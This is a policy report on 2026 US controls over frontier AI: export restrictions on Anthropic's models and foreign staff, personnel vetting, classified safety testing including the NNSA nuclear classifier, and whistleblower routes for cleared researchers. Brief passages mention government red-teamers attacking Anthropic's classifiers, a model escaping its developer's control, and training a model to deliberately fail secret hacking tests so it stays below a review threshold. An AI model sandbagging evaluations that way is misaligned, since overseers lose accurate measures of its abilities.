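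On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports (Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic's foreign-person employees had therefore had no access to Mythos 5 for 14 days and to Fable 5 for 18.

### Did the order cover permanent residents?

According to the Harvard Law Review essay, published after Bloomberg released the letter, the order relied on the definition of a foreign person in section 772.1 of the EAR. That definition excludes citizens, permanent residents and, generally, refugees and people with asylum.

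Many reports suggested that the order covered green-card holders. Anthropic's statement used "foreign national", which in ordinary speech can mean anyone without American citizenship. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, wrote that the order included the company's "non-citizen employees", which would include every green-card holder on the staff. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Top AI Scientist Locked Out* was the most confused. Its headline said that a prominent researcher had lost access because he was not American, but the article itself says that he has a green card and was exempt.

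Anthropic may have restricted access more cautiously than the law required. The company had hours to comply, faced criminal penalties and described the order in the broader terms. It has not said publicly whether employees who are permanent residents kept their access that weekend.

### Was the order lawful?

Export law probably gives the government more control over an AI company's staff than over its customers. Rozenshtein writes that a model's weights fit export controls most cleanly because they are the technology itself. Customers never receive the weights, which stay on the company's servers, but some employees work with them directly. Even if the controls covered only weights, a foreign person would therefore need a licence to train the model or study its internal workings.

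Most use of a model inside a company is more like a customer's, with an employee typing a request and reading the answer. The Commerce Department said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely in this way is not an export. Members of Congress seem to have shared that view, since the House passed a bill in January 2026 to extend export controls to remote access. Harvard Law Review compares a model with object code, the form of a program that a computer runs. The EAR exclude object code from deemed exports even though a determined engineer can sometimes recover the source code from it.

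The department's best reply is that a model reveals far more than an ordinary program does. A rival can ask it enough questions to train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this. Some individual answers may also count as controlled technology. But the June letter covered the models as a whole and identified no such answers, so it is hard to see how this argument would justify banning every foreign person from every use.

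An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued on 23 June. The government withdrew the order a week later, so it may not have to defend its reasoning in that lawsuit.

### Could the same thing happen at other companies?

Officials had apparently considered a much wider ban before they wrote to Anthropic. Just Security cites a report in The Information that administration officials had floated barring foreign employees at American AI companies from frontier models. The industry objected, and the executive order on AI that Trump signed at the start of June did not include the ban. This is one outlet's account of private discussions, so it does not show how seriously the White House took the idea or whether the ban would have covered permanent residents. Still, it makes it seem slightly less likely that officials included Anthropic's staff by accident.

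OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told employees that weekend that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere in the world, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which also draws on The Information. He said the company was still working out what the order meant for everyone else.

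The government has kept the option open. At a congressional hearing in July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said that other departments had not reviewed the June letter and had not needed to. He said companies now know that the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the voluntary process for showing new models to the government (S&P Global (2026)). Kessler was talking about models, but a new letter with the same standard wording would also affect staff.

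Mayer Brown suggests that the department could instead publish a temporary entry in its control list specifying the technical abilities that make a model a concern. Every developer would then know whether its models were covered and could apply for licences for its foreign staff before a release, rather than suddenly losing them.

### How many people are affected?

There is no public count of foreign persons at the leading AI companies. The statistic people usually cite comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. CSET estimated that roughly 70 percent of leading US-based AI researchers were foreign-born or foreign-educated as of July 2023.

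The estimate counts many more people than an export order would affect. It includes permanent residents, a researcher born in Toronto who became an American citizen in 2010, and an American who took a degree at Oxford. Only the rest, mostly people on visas, are foreign persons. The estimate suggests how much American AI owes to people and universities abroad, but it gives only a loose upper bound on the share of researchers who could lose access to a model. It also covers "leading" researchers across the country, who may differ from the staff of any one company.

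Newer data has the same weakness. Just Security cites the Global AI Talent Tracker, from the think tank MacroPolo, for the finding that 38 percent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other top AI conferences earned their first degree in China, up from 29 percent five years earlier. A Chinese degree does not establish a researcher's current citizenship, and many of these researchers may work outside the United States.

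Government records would help only a little in counting the companies' noncitizen employees. The immigration service publishes H-1B approvals by employer, but the number of approvals can differ from the number of current employees with that visa. The data also leaves out students on work permits and people on the O-1 visa for extraordinary ability, which suits prominent researchers. The companies could quickly produce the number from their personnel files.

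Even an export order that treats all foreign persons alike will tend to affect Indian and Chinese researchers for longer, because they generally wait longer for green cards. American law generally limits people born in any one country to about 7 percent of the green cards available each year, so applicants from India and China can wait many years while a French colleague gets one fairly quickly. After getting a green card, most people must wait another five years before they can apply for citizenship and then for a clearance.

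Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of the AI industry, predicted that the June order would persuade many Chinese-born researchers to return to China. That could happen if restrictions became routine, since China is recruiting hard. But the order lasted less than three weeks, and no figures yet show that it caused departures.

### How a company can keep foreign staff

Makers of aircraft and computer chips have dealt with deemed exports for decades. They use technology control plans, which set out in writing which employees may access controlled technology and how. The Commerce Department's guidance calls for management commitment, physical and information security, staff screening, training, and regular checks that the plan works.

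Under the usual plan, an aircraft maker can lock its controlled drawings in a folder and record who opens it. An AI company would have to change this plan because a model can produce controlled information that was never in any folder, in response to a question that seemed harmless. Just Security therefore proposes recording what employees ask internal models and what the models answer, so that the company can discover a release afterward and report it. This would not prevent the release, and it would give security staff a detailed record of what researchers are thinking about, which some researchers will dislike whatever their nationality.

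A good plan might leave most of the Indian visa holder's job unchanged. The company would keep the employee out of certain weapons-related tests, apply for a licence if a project needed one, and allow ordinary work on uncontrolled models. But the plan would not have protected the employee from the June order, because it put the whole model under control at once.

Just Security proposes vetting employees more deeply the more harm their access could cause. Most foreign employees would need only a check of their immigration status and of government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or run cyber and weapons tests would also answer questions about their foreign ties, such as regular travel to certain countries or business there. The few who could copy the weights or switch off a model's safeguards would go through something close to a clearance investigation, with a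 detailed questionnaire and continuous checks.

The ITAR contain a partial model for this. One section lets foreign companies that handle American military technology share it with some employees of other nationalities, after screening them for "substantive contacts" with countries of concern rather than judging them by nationality alone.

For security, it makes more sense to vet employees according to their access than their citizenship. A citizen who can copy the weights could do as much damage as a visa holder, and foreign intelligence services recruit citizens too. But the deemed-export rules don't require a company to vet citizens, so a plan written only to satisfy those rules would miss much of the insider risk.

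Federal law generally forbids employers from preferring citizens over refugees and most permanent residents unless a law, regulation or government contract requires it. A company that reserved all its frontier work for citizens, citing export controls, could break that law because the export rules do not require that restriction.

**California's law on background reports.** Most leading AI companies have their headquarters in California. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that hires an outside firm to investigate someone's character or way of life must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry, get the person's written permission and offer them a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told a Senate committee that this can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence. A counterintelligence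 report might reveal how investigators learned of a suspicious contact, and the company would have to offer a copy to the person being investigated.

The law also protects people from mistakes, which matters most to applicants with common names or relatives abroad. If Congress overrode the California law for sensitive AI jobs, as Just Security suggests it could, a researcher might lose a job because of a report they couldn't read or correct. Any exemption should probably include some way to appeal, as there is for clearance refusals.

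### Stricter rules for Chinese nationals

Exceptions in the EAR allow a company to share certain controlled technology with citizens of some partner countries without a licence. No comparable exception covers Chinese nationals, so the company has to apply for a licence for each person separately. The application must include a résumé, which officials examine for the risk that the technology will be passed to someone unauthorised. The employee cannot do the controlled work until the licence is granted, and approval may depend on conditions such as a technology control plan.

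The ITAR are even stricter, because the State Department has a policy of denying licences for Chinese nationals, so applying for one for military technology is usually pointless. An AI company can't always predict whether a model's answer will fall under the EAR or the ITAR. Just Security concludes that companies may have to keep Chinese nationals out of tests that try to draw weapons information from a model, but it sees no need to keep them off frontier models in general.

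These restrictions also don't apply to green card holders. A Chinese citizen with permanent residence is not a foreign person under the export rules, so a company needs no export licence to let that researcher work on a controlled model in California. The same researcher cannot get a clearance and would almost certainly not get a limited access authorization. This is the widest gap between the export rules and the clearance rules. The researcher may find it strange to be allowed to work with a frontier model's weights but not to read a Secret memo about how the Army uses the model, while officials who think that Chinese citizenship is itself a security risk will find the export rules too loose.

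### The government's offer to help with vetting

A week before the letter to Anthropic, the administration had offered AI companies help with protecting the most advanced models. The White House memorandum NSPM-11 tells the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with "willing" companies for this purpose. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI*, this help could include sharing threat intelligence, testing defences together and "assisting with personnel vetting". The NSA takes part through its AI Security Center (Small Wars Journal, 2026).

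The government can check things that no private firm can. For example, it might know from intercepted messages that a foreign intelligence service has approached an engineer. Just Security proposes that the agencies keep that information and send the company only a recommendation about the engineer's access. This arrangement might also ease the problem with California's law, because the company would not be buying a report from an outside investigator.

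A company would find it hard to ignore such a recommendation, even if it were formally free to. The recommendation would therefore work much like a clearance decision, but without published guidelines or a right of appeal unless someone added them. Researchers who have criticised the government might also worry about who was checking them, particularly at a company fighting the Pentagon in court.

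The agencies had 120 days, until 3 October 2026, to form the partnerships. In July, Just Security still described the vetting help as something that might happen. Agencies do not have to announce such arrangements and could classify parts of them, so outsiders may not learn which companies accepted. Passing the government's check would not give a visa holder the legal right to use an export-controlled model. The company would still need a licence from the Commerce Department, or an exemption like the one Lutnick gave Anthropic's staff on 26 June.

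## What happens when safety tests are classified?

Some safety tests depend on knowledge that only governments have. To find out whether a model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, a tester has to know whether its answers are right, and the people who know are cleared specialists at the government's weapons laboratories. A company's uncleared researchers might mistake a convincing but wrong answer for a dangerous one, or miss an unremarkable sentence that solves a real design problem. The specialists can't tell those researchers which answers were right, because that would give away weapons secrets.

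Other dangers depend less on secrets. Much of the chemistry relevant to weapons is in published journals. In October 2026 the data company Scale AI published DualChem, a test of chemistry risks, through a partnership with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), as FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports. Hacking falls in between, because security researchers publish much of what they know but the NSA keeps some techniques and software flaws secret.

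Testers in any field have another reason to hide their questions. Once a test is public, a developer can train a model on it, deliberately or by accident, which makes the model's scores much less informative. But preventing this requires only confidentiality, which a university or company can maintain without classifying anything.

### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic's work with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the Energy Department agency that maintains US nuclear weapons, is the best-documented case of secret expertise being turned into a safeguard that people without clearances can run. In April 2024, NNSA experts began "red teaming" Claude 3 Sonnet, or trying to get dangerous answers out of it. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that Anthropic believed this was the first use of a frontier model in a Top Secret environment.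 Gault's *Anthropic Has a Plan* (2025) reports that the testers used Top Secret servers the Energy Department already had in Amazon's cloud. They later tested newer versions of Claude in the same way.

After about a year, the NNSA wrote a list of nuclear risk indicators, which are signs that distinguish conversations about building a weapon from those about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that let the agency share it with Anthropic's team. Anthropic's policy and safeguards staff then turned the list into a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign, the company explained in August 2025.

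The NNSA could not share its secrets, and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations, so they tested the classifier on invented ones. Anthropic took example prompts from the NNSA and generated others, more than 300 according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*. It ran them through the classifier and sent the results to the NNSA, whose experts checked each label. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier and repeated the process.

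In the published test, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the benign ones. It labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. About 73 percent of the prompts must have been concerning, because every error was a missed concerning prompt, and the misses were 5.2 percent of the concerning prompts but 3.8 percent of all prompts. If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were concerning and about 80 were benign, and the classifier missed about 11 of the concerning ones.

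Zero false positives on 80 benign prompts is weaker evidence than it sounds. A classifier that wrongly flagged 3 percent of harmless conversations would still pass that test about one time in eleven. On a public service, almost nobody who mentions nuclear weapons is trying to build one. If 100,000 people ask harmless questions about them, a 1 percent error rate would produce a thousand false alarms, probably far more than the number of real ones.

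After Anthropic switched the classifier on for a share of Claude's traffic, news from the Middle East led people to discuss nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. A second step, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly identified them as harmless. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know it was running.

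Anthropic offered its approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. It published the method and the accuracy figures, but not the indicators or anything about how Claude did in the Top Secret tests.

That last omission makes it hard to judge the strongest criticism of the project. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls Anthropic's promise "security theater", according to the institute's summary of her view. She argues that a language model is only as good as its training data, so the classifier is moot if Claude never had access to nuclear secrets (AI Now Institute). One reply is that a model could still save a weapons programme time by collecting and explaining scattered public material. But the basic science is 80 years old, as Gault points out, and North Korea built a bomb without help from a chatbot. The NNSA presumably knows whether Claude's answers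 ever went beyond public material, but outsiders can't tell whether the classifier guards against a serious danger or a remote one.

The arrangement also depends on good relations with the government. Salem reports in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department began reviewing all its contracts with Anthropic when Trump ordered agencies to stop using the company's technology in February 2026. Anthropic owns the classifier and could keep running it, but it would still need cleared experts to discover whether a new model could provide information that the old indicators did not cover.

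### The order of 2 June 2026

The government now has a formal process for assessing models' hacking abilities, which grew out of alarm about the abilities of Anthropic's Mythos. In May 2026 the White House was considering reviewing all new models before release, and some officials wanted the government to have first access to models but no power to block their release, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). In an early outline of the executive order, the White House asked companies for 90 days of access. It dropped that version after the industry complained, and Trump signed a milder one on 2 June, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*.

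Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency 60 days to create "a classified benchmarking process" for models' "advanced cyber capabilities". They also had to set a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides whether a model is above the threshold after consulting other officials.

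Developers can ask for this decision while a model is in development. If the model is covered, they can give the government access for up to 30 days and help it choose "trusted partners" that will get the model early, partly so that operators of critical infrastructure can strengthen their defences. All of this is voluntary, and a clause in the order rules out treating it as a licensing requirement.

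Under the order, the 30 days run up to the day the developer plans to give the model to other trusted partners. News reports usually describe them as the time before public release, but the public may have to wait longer because the partners get their own period of early access first.

The classified benchmarks cover only hacking. The order does not mention nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, or models deceiving their developers. A model could complete the process without anyone in government testing it for these risks, unless another agency did so separately.

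Critics doubt that the process is voluntary. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's two strongest models. Two weeks after that, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to only a small group of partners at the government's request. Sam Altman publicly called this "bad news" but complied, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that a company that has seen what happened to Anthropic will not feel free to refuse such a request. The order contains no penalty for staying out, and OpenAI's delay lasted less than two weeks, but a company deciding whether to cooperate will pay more attention to the export controls than to the order's wording.

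### The August framework

The rules for the voluntary review are in a separate document, which the White House finished just before its deadline of 1 August. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials went through the finished text with companies that also included Meta and Nvidia. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a person familiar with the meeting as saying that only a handful attended. The administration planned to give the details only to companies that take part, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), so outsiders know about them mainly from people whom officials briefed.

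Axios published the first account of the contents the same day. A model is covered if it is closed (its weights are not public), has "state-of-the-art" abilities and poses risks to national security. Axios's sources found no clear definition of the last two conditions. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release, so that the government tests roughly what customers will get. But this leaves companies little time to fix serious problems. Officials from different agencies review the models.

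During the review, the models would stay in high-security environments, with detailed logs of who opens them, and "employees would be limited from accessing models". Axios did not specify whose employees. Nolan takes the phrase to mean that a company's own staff would lose some access to their model while the government examines it. That would be drastic, because safety researchers spend the last weeks before a release fixing faults, and other staff may already be using the model in their daily work. It would also limit companies' internal use of unreleased models, which Nolan describes as a blind spot in many earlier proposals.

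The limits may instead apply only to the copy that the government examines, in which case the company's researchers could keep using their own. This milder reading fits the June order better, because the order requires safeguards against insider threats and leaks when officials get access to a company's model, and a guarded copy with an access log would provide them. Only the text of the framework could settle the question. None of the reports links the limits to clearances or citizenship.

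The reasons for keeping the framework secret have shifted. The June order classifies the benchmarking process but not the framework. On 3 August a White House official seemed to accept this, telling Axios that the fact that things are unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Four days later Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September, as it describes in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026).

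On 30 October the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found on its framework for reviewing AI models before release. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the list of records. The framework is a seven-page Word document dated 31 July and titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The government withheld all of it, partly under the national security exemption, and warned that disclosures could cause "grave damage".

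That exemption applies only to properly classified information. If the framework was already classified when officials went through it with the companies on 4 August, everyone who saw the classified parts needed a clearance. Otherwise, someone must have classified it afterward, or the companies saw a version without the classified passages. The government has not said which happened.

Most of the other records are emails to AI companies naming the trusted partners that may use a covered model early. The government says the names come from confidential customer lists, so it is protecting the companies' commercial secrets as well as government secrets. The first of these emails is dated 25 June, the day before OpenAI's limited preview of GPT-5.6. Officials were therefore approving early users five weeks before they finished the framework that governs those approvals.

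No revised text has become public. As of early November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons for withholding the text. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) includes among its unresolved points whether the framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments. This matters especially to Britain, whose AI Security Institute regularly tests American models.

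### Smaller developers

Secret rules are hardest on companies that weren't consulted about them. A startup cannot work out whether its next model will be covered if "state-of-the-art" has no definition and the threshold is classified. It also cannot plan a launch around a review whose procedures it hasn't seen. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google know the rules and commented on them in draft. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that a coalition from the left and the right wants the rules published.

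Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, complain instead that the framework leaves their models out. It also contains a clause against reading it as a restriction on open models after release. Some of Nolan's sources thought the exclusion could help companies trying to catch up with the leaders, since they will face fewer obstacles, but others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models because the government had reviewed them. A hospital or bank choosing between two systems might well treat a completed review as a government endorsement, even if the review covered only hacking.

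The exemption is also odd from a security standpoint. Some of the models that worry Washington most are open-weight ones from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and a voluntary American review was never likely to cover them. Officials told the industry at the August meeting that they might add open models later, according to the Daily Signal's *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). Reviewing an open model would in one way be more urgent than reviewing a closed one, because the developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

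Defenders of the secrecy told the Daily Signal that national security requires it and that the document is still changing. Neil Chilson, who leads AI policy at the Abundance Institute, a group that generally favours light regulation, said there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but "no good reason to hide how the program works". His distinction seems right. Someone who knew the exact hacking tasks could train a model to fail them on purpose and stay below the threshold. Knowing how long a review lasts or how to appeal a decision would not help anyone cheat.

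### What companies disclose about government tests

Companies describe their safety tests in system cards, long documents published with new models. The cards vary widely in how much they reveal about the government's role. In its May 2025 card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic disclosed that it relies on the NNSA to test its models for nuclear risks, does not publish the results, and receives only high-level measurements and guidance, not the full findings.

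OpenAI's August 2025 card for GPT-5 gave independent researchers a starting point that Anthropic's nuclear passage did not. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute had both tested the model's cyber, biological and chemical abilities and its safeguards, and the card described in general terms some weaknesses that the British team had found. Independent researchers can use such a description to decide where to look and try to find similar faults.

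The difference has more to do with the subject of the tests than with the companies. Anthropic has been similarly open about its work with CAISI and the British institute, whose testers attacked the classifiers that guard its models. It named the kinds of weakness they found before and after release, and described how it used their findings to strengthen the safeguards. These testers were attacking a company's product, so the company could publish most of what they learned, whereas the sensitive part of the nuclear tests was the government's own knowledge.

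Hacking tests used to resemble the first kind. CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024 to test their models before and after release, and published some of its results. The June order moves the main decision to the NSA and gives the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent, only a consulting role. Days after Trump signed the order, the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models (De Mooy 2026, *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*). If that is still the policy, the public will learn the government's findings only if a company includes them in a system card. Companies have an obvious reason to say more about good results than bad ones.

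### Can anyone check the results?

The best argument for classified hacking tests is that the NSA knows things no outside tester does. A public benchmark can measure whether a model finds flaws that researchers planted or already knew about. Only an intelligence agency could recognise that a model had rediscovered a method used by a foreign spy service, or had found a flaw in equipment the military relies on. Those results ought to delay a release, but the agency could not explain them in public without warning the people it is watching.

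Secret tests can be wrong, and fewer people can notice the mistakes. A model's score depends heavily on how the testers phrase the tasks, which tools they give it and how long they let it run. In ordinary research, other people can expose a mistake by repeating the experiment and getting a different result. For the classified tests, the NSA's director both helps set the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that this leaves no outside party with the expertise to catch mistakes. Part of the NSA's job is breaking into foreign computer networks, so it has its own uses for a model that is good at hacking and might not be a neutral judge of how soon everyone else should have it.

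If the benchmark understates a model's abilities, a dangerous model goes on sale with the government's apparent approval. If it overstates them, hospitals and software companies wait for a tool that could have helped them fix their systems. Because the developer is not allowed to see the test, it cannot show that the test was wrong.

Secrecy can also make it harder to fix a model. Suppose the NSA finds that an unreleased model is very good at attacking a certain kind of industrial equipment. The engineers who could train the model to refuse such requests are mostly uncleared. The order allows officials to share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", which leaves the choice to the officials. The NNSA solved the same problem by writing indicators that uncleared staff could use, but only after a year of testing. A 30-day review of a model that is almost ready for sale leaves little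 time for anything similar. The agencies could prepare the indicators in advance, though they may not anticipate a new model's most worrying abilities.

The federation proposes bringing in cleared outsiders. The government already funds research centres, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, that have secure buildings, cleared staff and experience in both AI and cybersecurity. Their contracts restrict outside work, so they don't depend on money from the developers. One of them could check the NSA's standards, while the agencies would keep the final decision. This would slow the process, and the centres still rely on the Pentagon for much of their income, but someone other than the NSA would have a chance to find a faulty test.

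De Mooy, a policy consultant, would keep the tests secret and publish the rules around them. Export controls on encryption worked like this for decades. The government published the key lengths that triggered a review, so companies knew whether their products needed one, but kept its assessment methods classified. The nearest equivalent for AI is the amount of computation used to train a model. An earlier federal rule set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union's is 10²⁵. A developer can calculate this number before training begins, but no one can calculate in advance how a model will do on a secret test of hacking ability.

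As De Mooy concedes, however, computation is a poor measure of danger. A company can stay just under the limit, better methods can produce a more capable model with the same computation, and further training can make a model much more capable at little cost. She would therefore use a public computation limit only to decide which models to examine, and classified tests to decide what to do about them. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model unless officials invoked a specific legal power to stop it. She would also have the government publish yearly figures on how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and what it decided. Foreign intelligence services would learn very little from those figures, and Congress could at least see whether the reviews ever change anything.

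## What can companies and their staff no longer say?

Cleared employees may not share classified information with anyone the government has not approved to hear it, which rules out most of their colleagues. They can discuss the rest of their work as freely as their employer allows, and they have lawful ways to report a danger. Companies face a similar limit on what they publish about classified contracts. But some of the disputes over secrecy in 2026 were about the companies' own secrets. For example, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers that autumn, neither side mentioned classified information.

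### What the nondisclosure agreement covers

The agreement that every cleared person signs restricts particular information, not whole subjects. As far as the government is concerned, a cleared OpenAI researcher may publish a paper on why models invent facts, or tell a newspaper that the Pentagon contract was a mistake, as long as they reveal nothing classified.

It can be hard for staff to tell which information they must keep secret. The United States Government's *Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement* covers classified information, but also unclassified information that meets the standards for classification while officials decide whether to classify it. A researcher who has signed it and reports a worrying discovery to the military may therefore have to wait for that decision before publishing. Signers also agree that all classified material they receive remains under the government's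 control. If a researcher takes classified notes in a secure room, they must hand them over on demand, and an employer such as OpenAI has no claim to them.

The realistic penalty for most breaches is losing the clearance and with it the job. But the Espionage Act allows up to ten years in prison for each count of giving national defence information to someone not entitled to it, and it has no exception for people who meant to warn the public. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to five years and three months in prison for sending The Intercept one classified report about Russian election hacking.

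### When the government has to read a draft first

Form 4414, the extra agreement for access to SCI, requires signers to submit their writing for review if it contains SCI, appears to contain it or describes the activities that produce it. The basic agreement has no review requirement. Form 4414 applies to all kinds of writing, including slides, blog posts and even fiction. The agency agrees to respond within 30 working days.

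How much review affects an AI researcher depends on the subject. A paper on a training method that has nothing to do with intelligence work needs no review. A conference talk about helping intelligence analysts use a model probably does, even if the speaker is sure it is harmless. A six-week wait for approval can cause the speaker to miss the conference.

Skipping the review can be expensive even if the text contains no secrets. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take all the earnings from a former CIA officer's memoir because he had not submitted it for review. The government did not argue that the book revealed anything classified. Under the basic agreement, by contrast, signers forfeit only what they earn from disclosing classified information.

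Reviewers are supposed to remove secrets but leave criticism in. Five former officials sued, complaining that the reviews were slow and the standards vague, but a federal appeals court upheld the system in 2021.

### A fault in a classified deployment

Suppose a cleared safety researcher at OpenAI finds that ChatGPT, when it summarises long intelligence reports on a Secret network, sometimes leaves out the warning that a source is unreliable. An officer who reads only the summary could order a strike based on that source, so the researcher wants other people to know about the problem.

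The reports are classified, and the fault may be classified too. Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify the vulnerabilities of systems that matter to national security, and an enemy who knew about this fault could exploit it by planting false reports.

But the public version of ChatGPT may have the same fault. If the researcher can reproduce it there with invented reports, the result comes from the company's own work and would not normally be classified. The researcher could then warn uncleared colleagues about the public model without mentioning the military's copy. This is probably the best way to get the fault fixed, since most of the people who could retrain the model have no clearance. The researcher would be wise to ask a security officer first, because the idea for the test came from something seen in a classified setting.

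The table shows whom the researcher could lawfully tell. METR, in the third row, is a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

| Recipient | Classified details | Unclassified version |
|---|---|---|
| Cleared colleague on the contract | Yes, with a need to know and in an approved place | Yes |
| Uncleared colleague | No | Yes, if company rules allow |
| Outside evaluator, such as METR | Only if the government has cleared the evaluator and approved the disclosure | Usually only with the company's permission |
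| Military official who oversees the contract | Yes, with a clearance and a need to know | Yes |
| Inspector general | Yes, through a secure channel | Yes |
| Congress | Yes, through set procedures | Yes |
| Press | No, and it could be a crime | Not a breach of classification rules, but the company may treat it as a breach of its own |

The researcher should normally go to the military official first, because that person can warn users the same day. The other government routes matter if the official ignores the problem or wants to hide it. The researcher could also challenge the classification. The executive order forbids officials to classify information to conceal a violation of the law or prevent embarrassment, and it allows people with authorised access to object without retribution. If the agency rejects the challenge, an interagency panel can hear an appeal.

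Even if staff leave out the classified details, the company's confidentiality rules still apply to what they tell an outside evaluator. If the evaluator employs foreign persons, sharing some technical information might also require an export licence.

### Taking a classified complaint to Congress

The Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998 lets contractors' employees report an "urgent concern" about an intelligence activity to Congress. The employee first goes to an inspector general, an official who investigates wrongdoing inside an agency. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint seems credible and send it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not find it credible, the employee may approach the committees directly, but must first notify the agency and follow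 its instructions for contacting them securely.

This route has failed to work on time at least once. For weeks in 2019, the acting Director of National Intelligence held back a complaint about President Trump's dealings with Ukraine, although an inspector general had found the complaint credible and urgent.

It may not suit the researcher's complaint either. OpenAI says the Pentagon's intelligence agencies do not use its service under the contract, so officials could argue that a fault at a combat headquarters is unrelated to an intelligence activity. The researcher could still use the Pentagon inspector general's hotline, which accepts classified complaints over secure networks, or send a congressional committee an unclassified message and let its cleared staff arrange a secure meeting. Presidents of both parties have disputed how far employees may give Congress classified information without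 permission, so the researcher would need legal advice, but the lawyer couldn't hear the classified details without the government's approval.

### Protection from retaliation

The nondisclosure agreement does not override any of these routes. In its tenth paragraph, the United States Government acknowledges that signers keep their existing rights to communicate with Congress, report to an inspector general and rely on "any other whistleblower protection". The Director of National Intelligence added the entire paragraph in a revision of the form, according to FAS's *DNI Issues New Classified Information Nondisclosure Agreement*.

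The next paragraph lists particular laws and could easily confuse a researcher at an AI company. Several of those laws protect only civil servants or soldiers. The list omits the main one for employees of defence contractors, section 4701 of title 10 of the US Code, though the general wording about other protections covers it.

Section 4701 forbids a contractor to dismiss or demote someone for reporting a violation of law related to a defence contract, gross mismanagement of such a contract, or "a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety". It covers reports to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who manage the contract, and company staff who handle misconduct. The Pentagon's inspector general investigates complaints of retaliation. An employee can sue in federal court if the department denies relief or takes too long. But the law creates no new right to disclose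 classified information, and it does not mention journalists.

An AI company might also dispute whether section 4701 applies to it. Congress wrote the law for contracts and grants, and the companies' July 2025 prototype deals are "other transaction agreements", a separate category.

Section 4701 excludes work for intelligence agencies. A different law forbids retaliation against contractors' staff who do this work, but it leaves enforcement to the president and gives employees no comparable right to sue. The government can also harm a whistleblower directly by withdrawing their clearance. The law bars officials from doing this as a reprisal, but courts have been very reluctant to review clearance decisions since the Supreme Court's ruling in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988).

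All these protections depend heavily on inspectors general, whom the president can remove. Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general and more than a dozen others in January 2025.

### How California's law compares

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects a different set of warnings. It covers frontier developers' employees who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague who can investigate the problem. The act protects them if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has violated it or that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger because of a "catastrophic risk". Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and brief their directors every quarter. An employee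 who wins a lawsuit over retaliation can recover legal fees.

The law would do little to help the researcher in the example. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It must also arise in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. An unreliable summary that leads to a bad airstrike would probably not qualify. The definition also excludes the lawful activity of the federal government.

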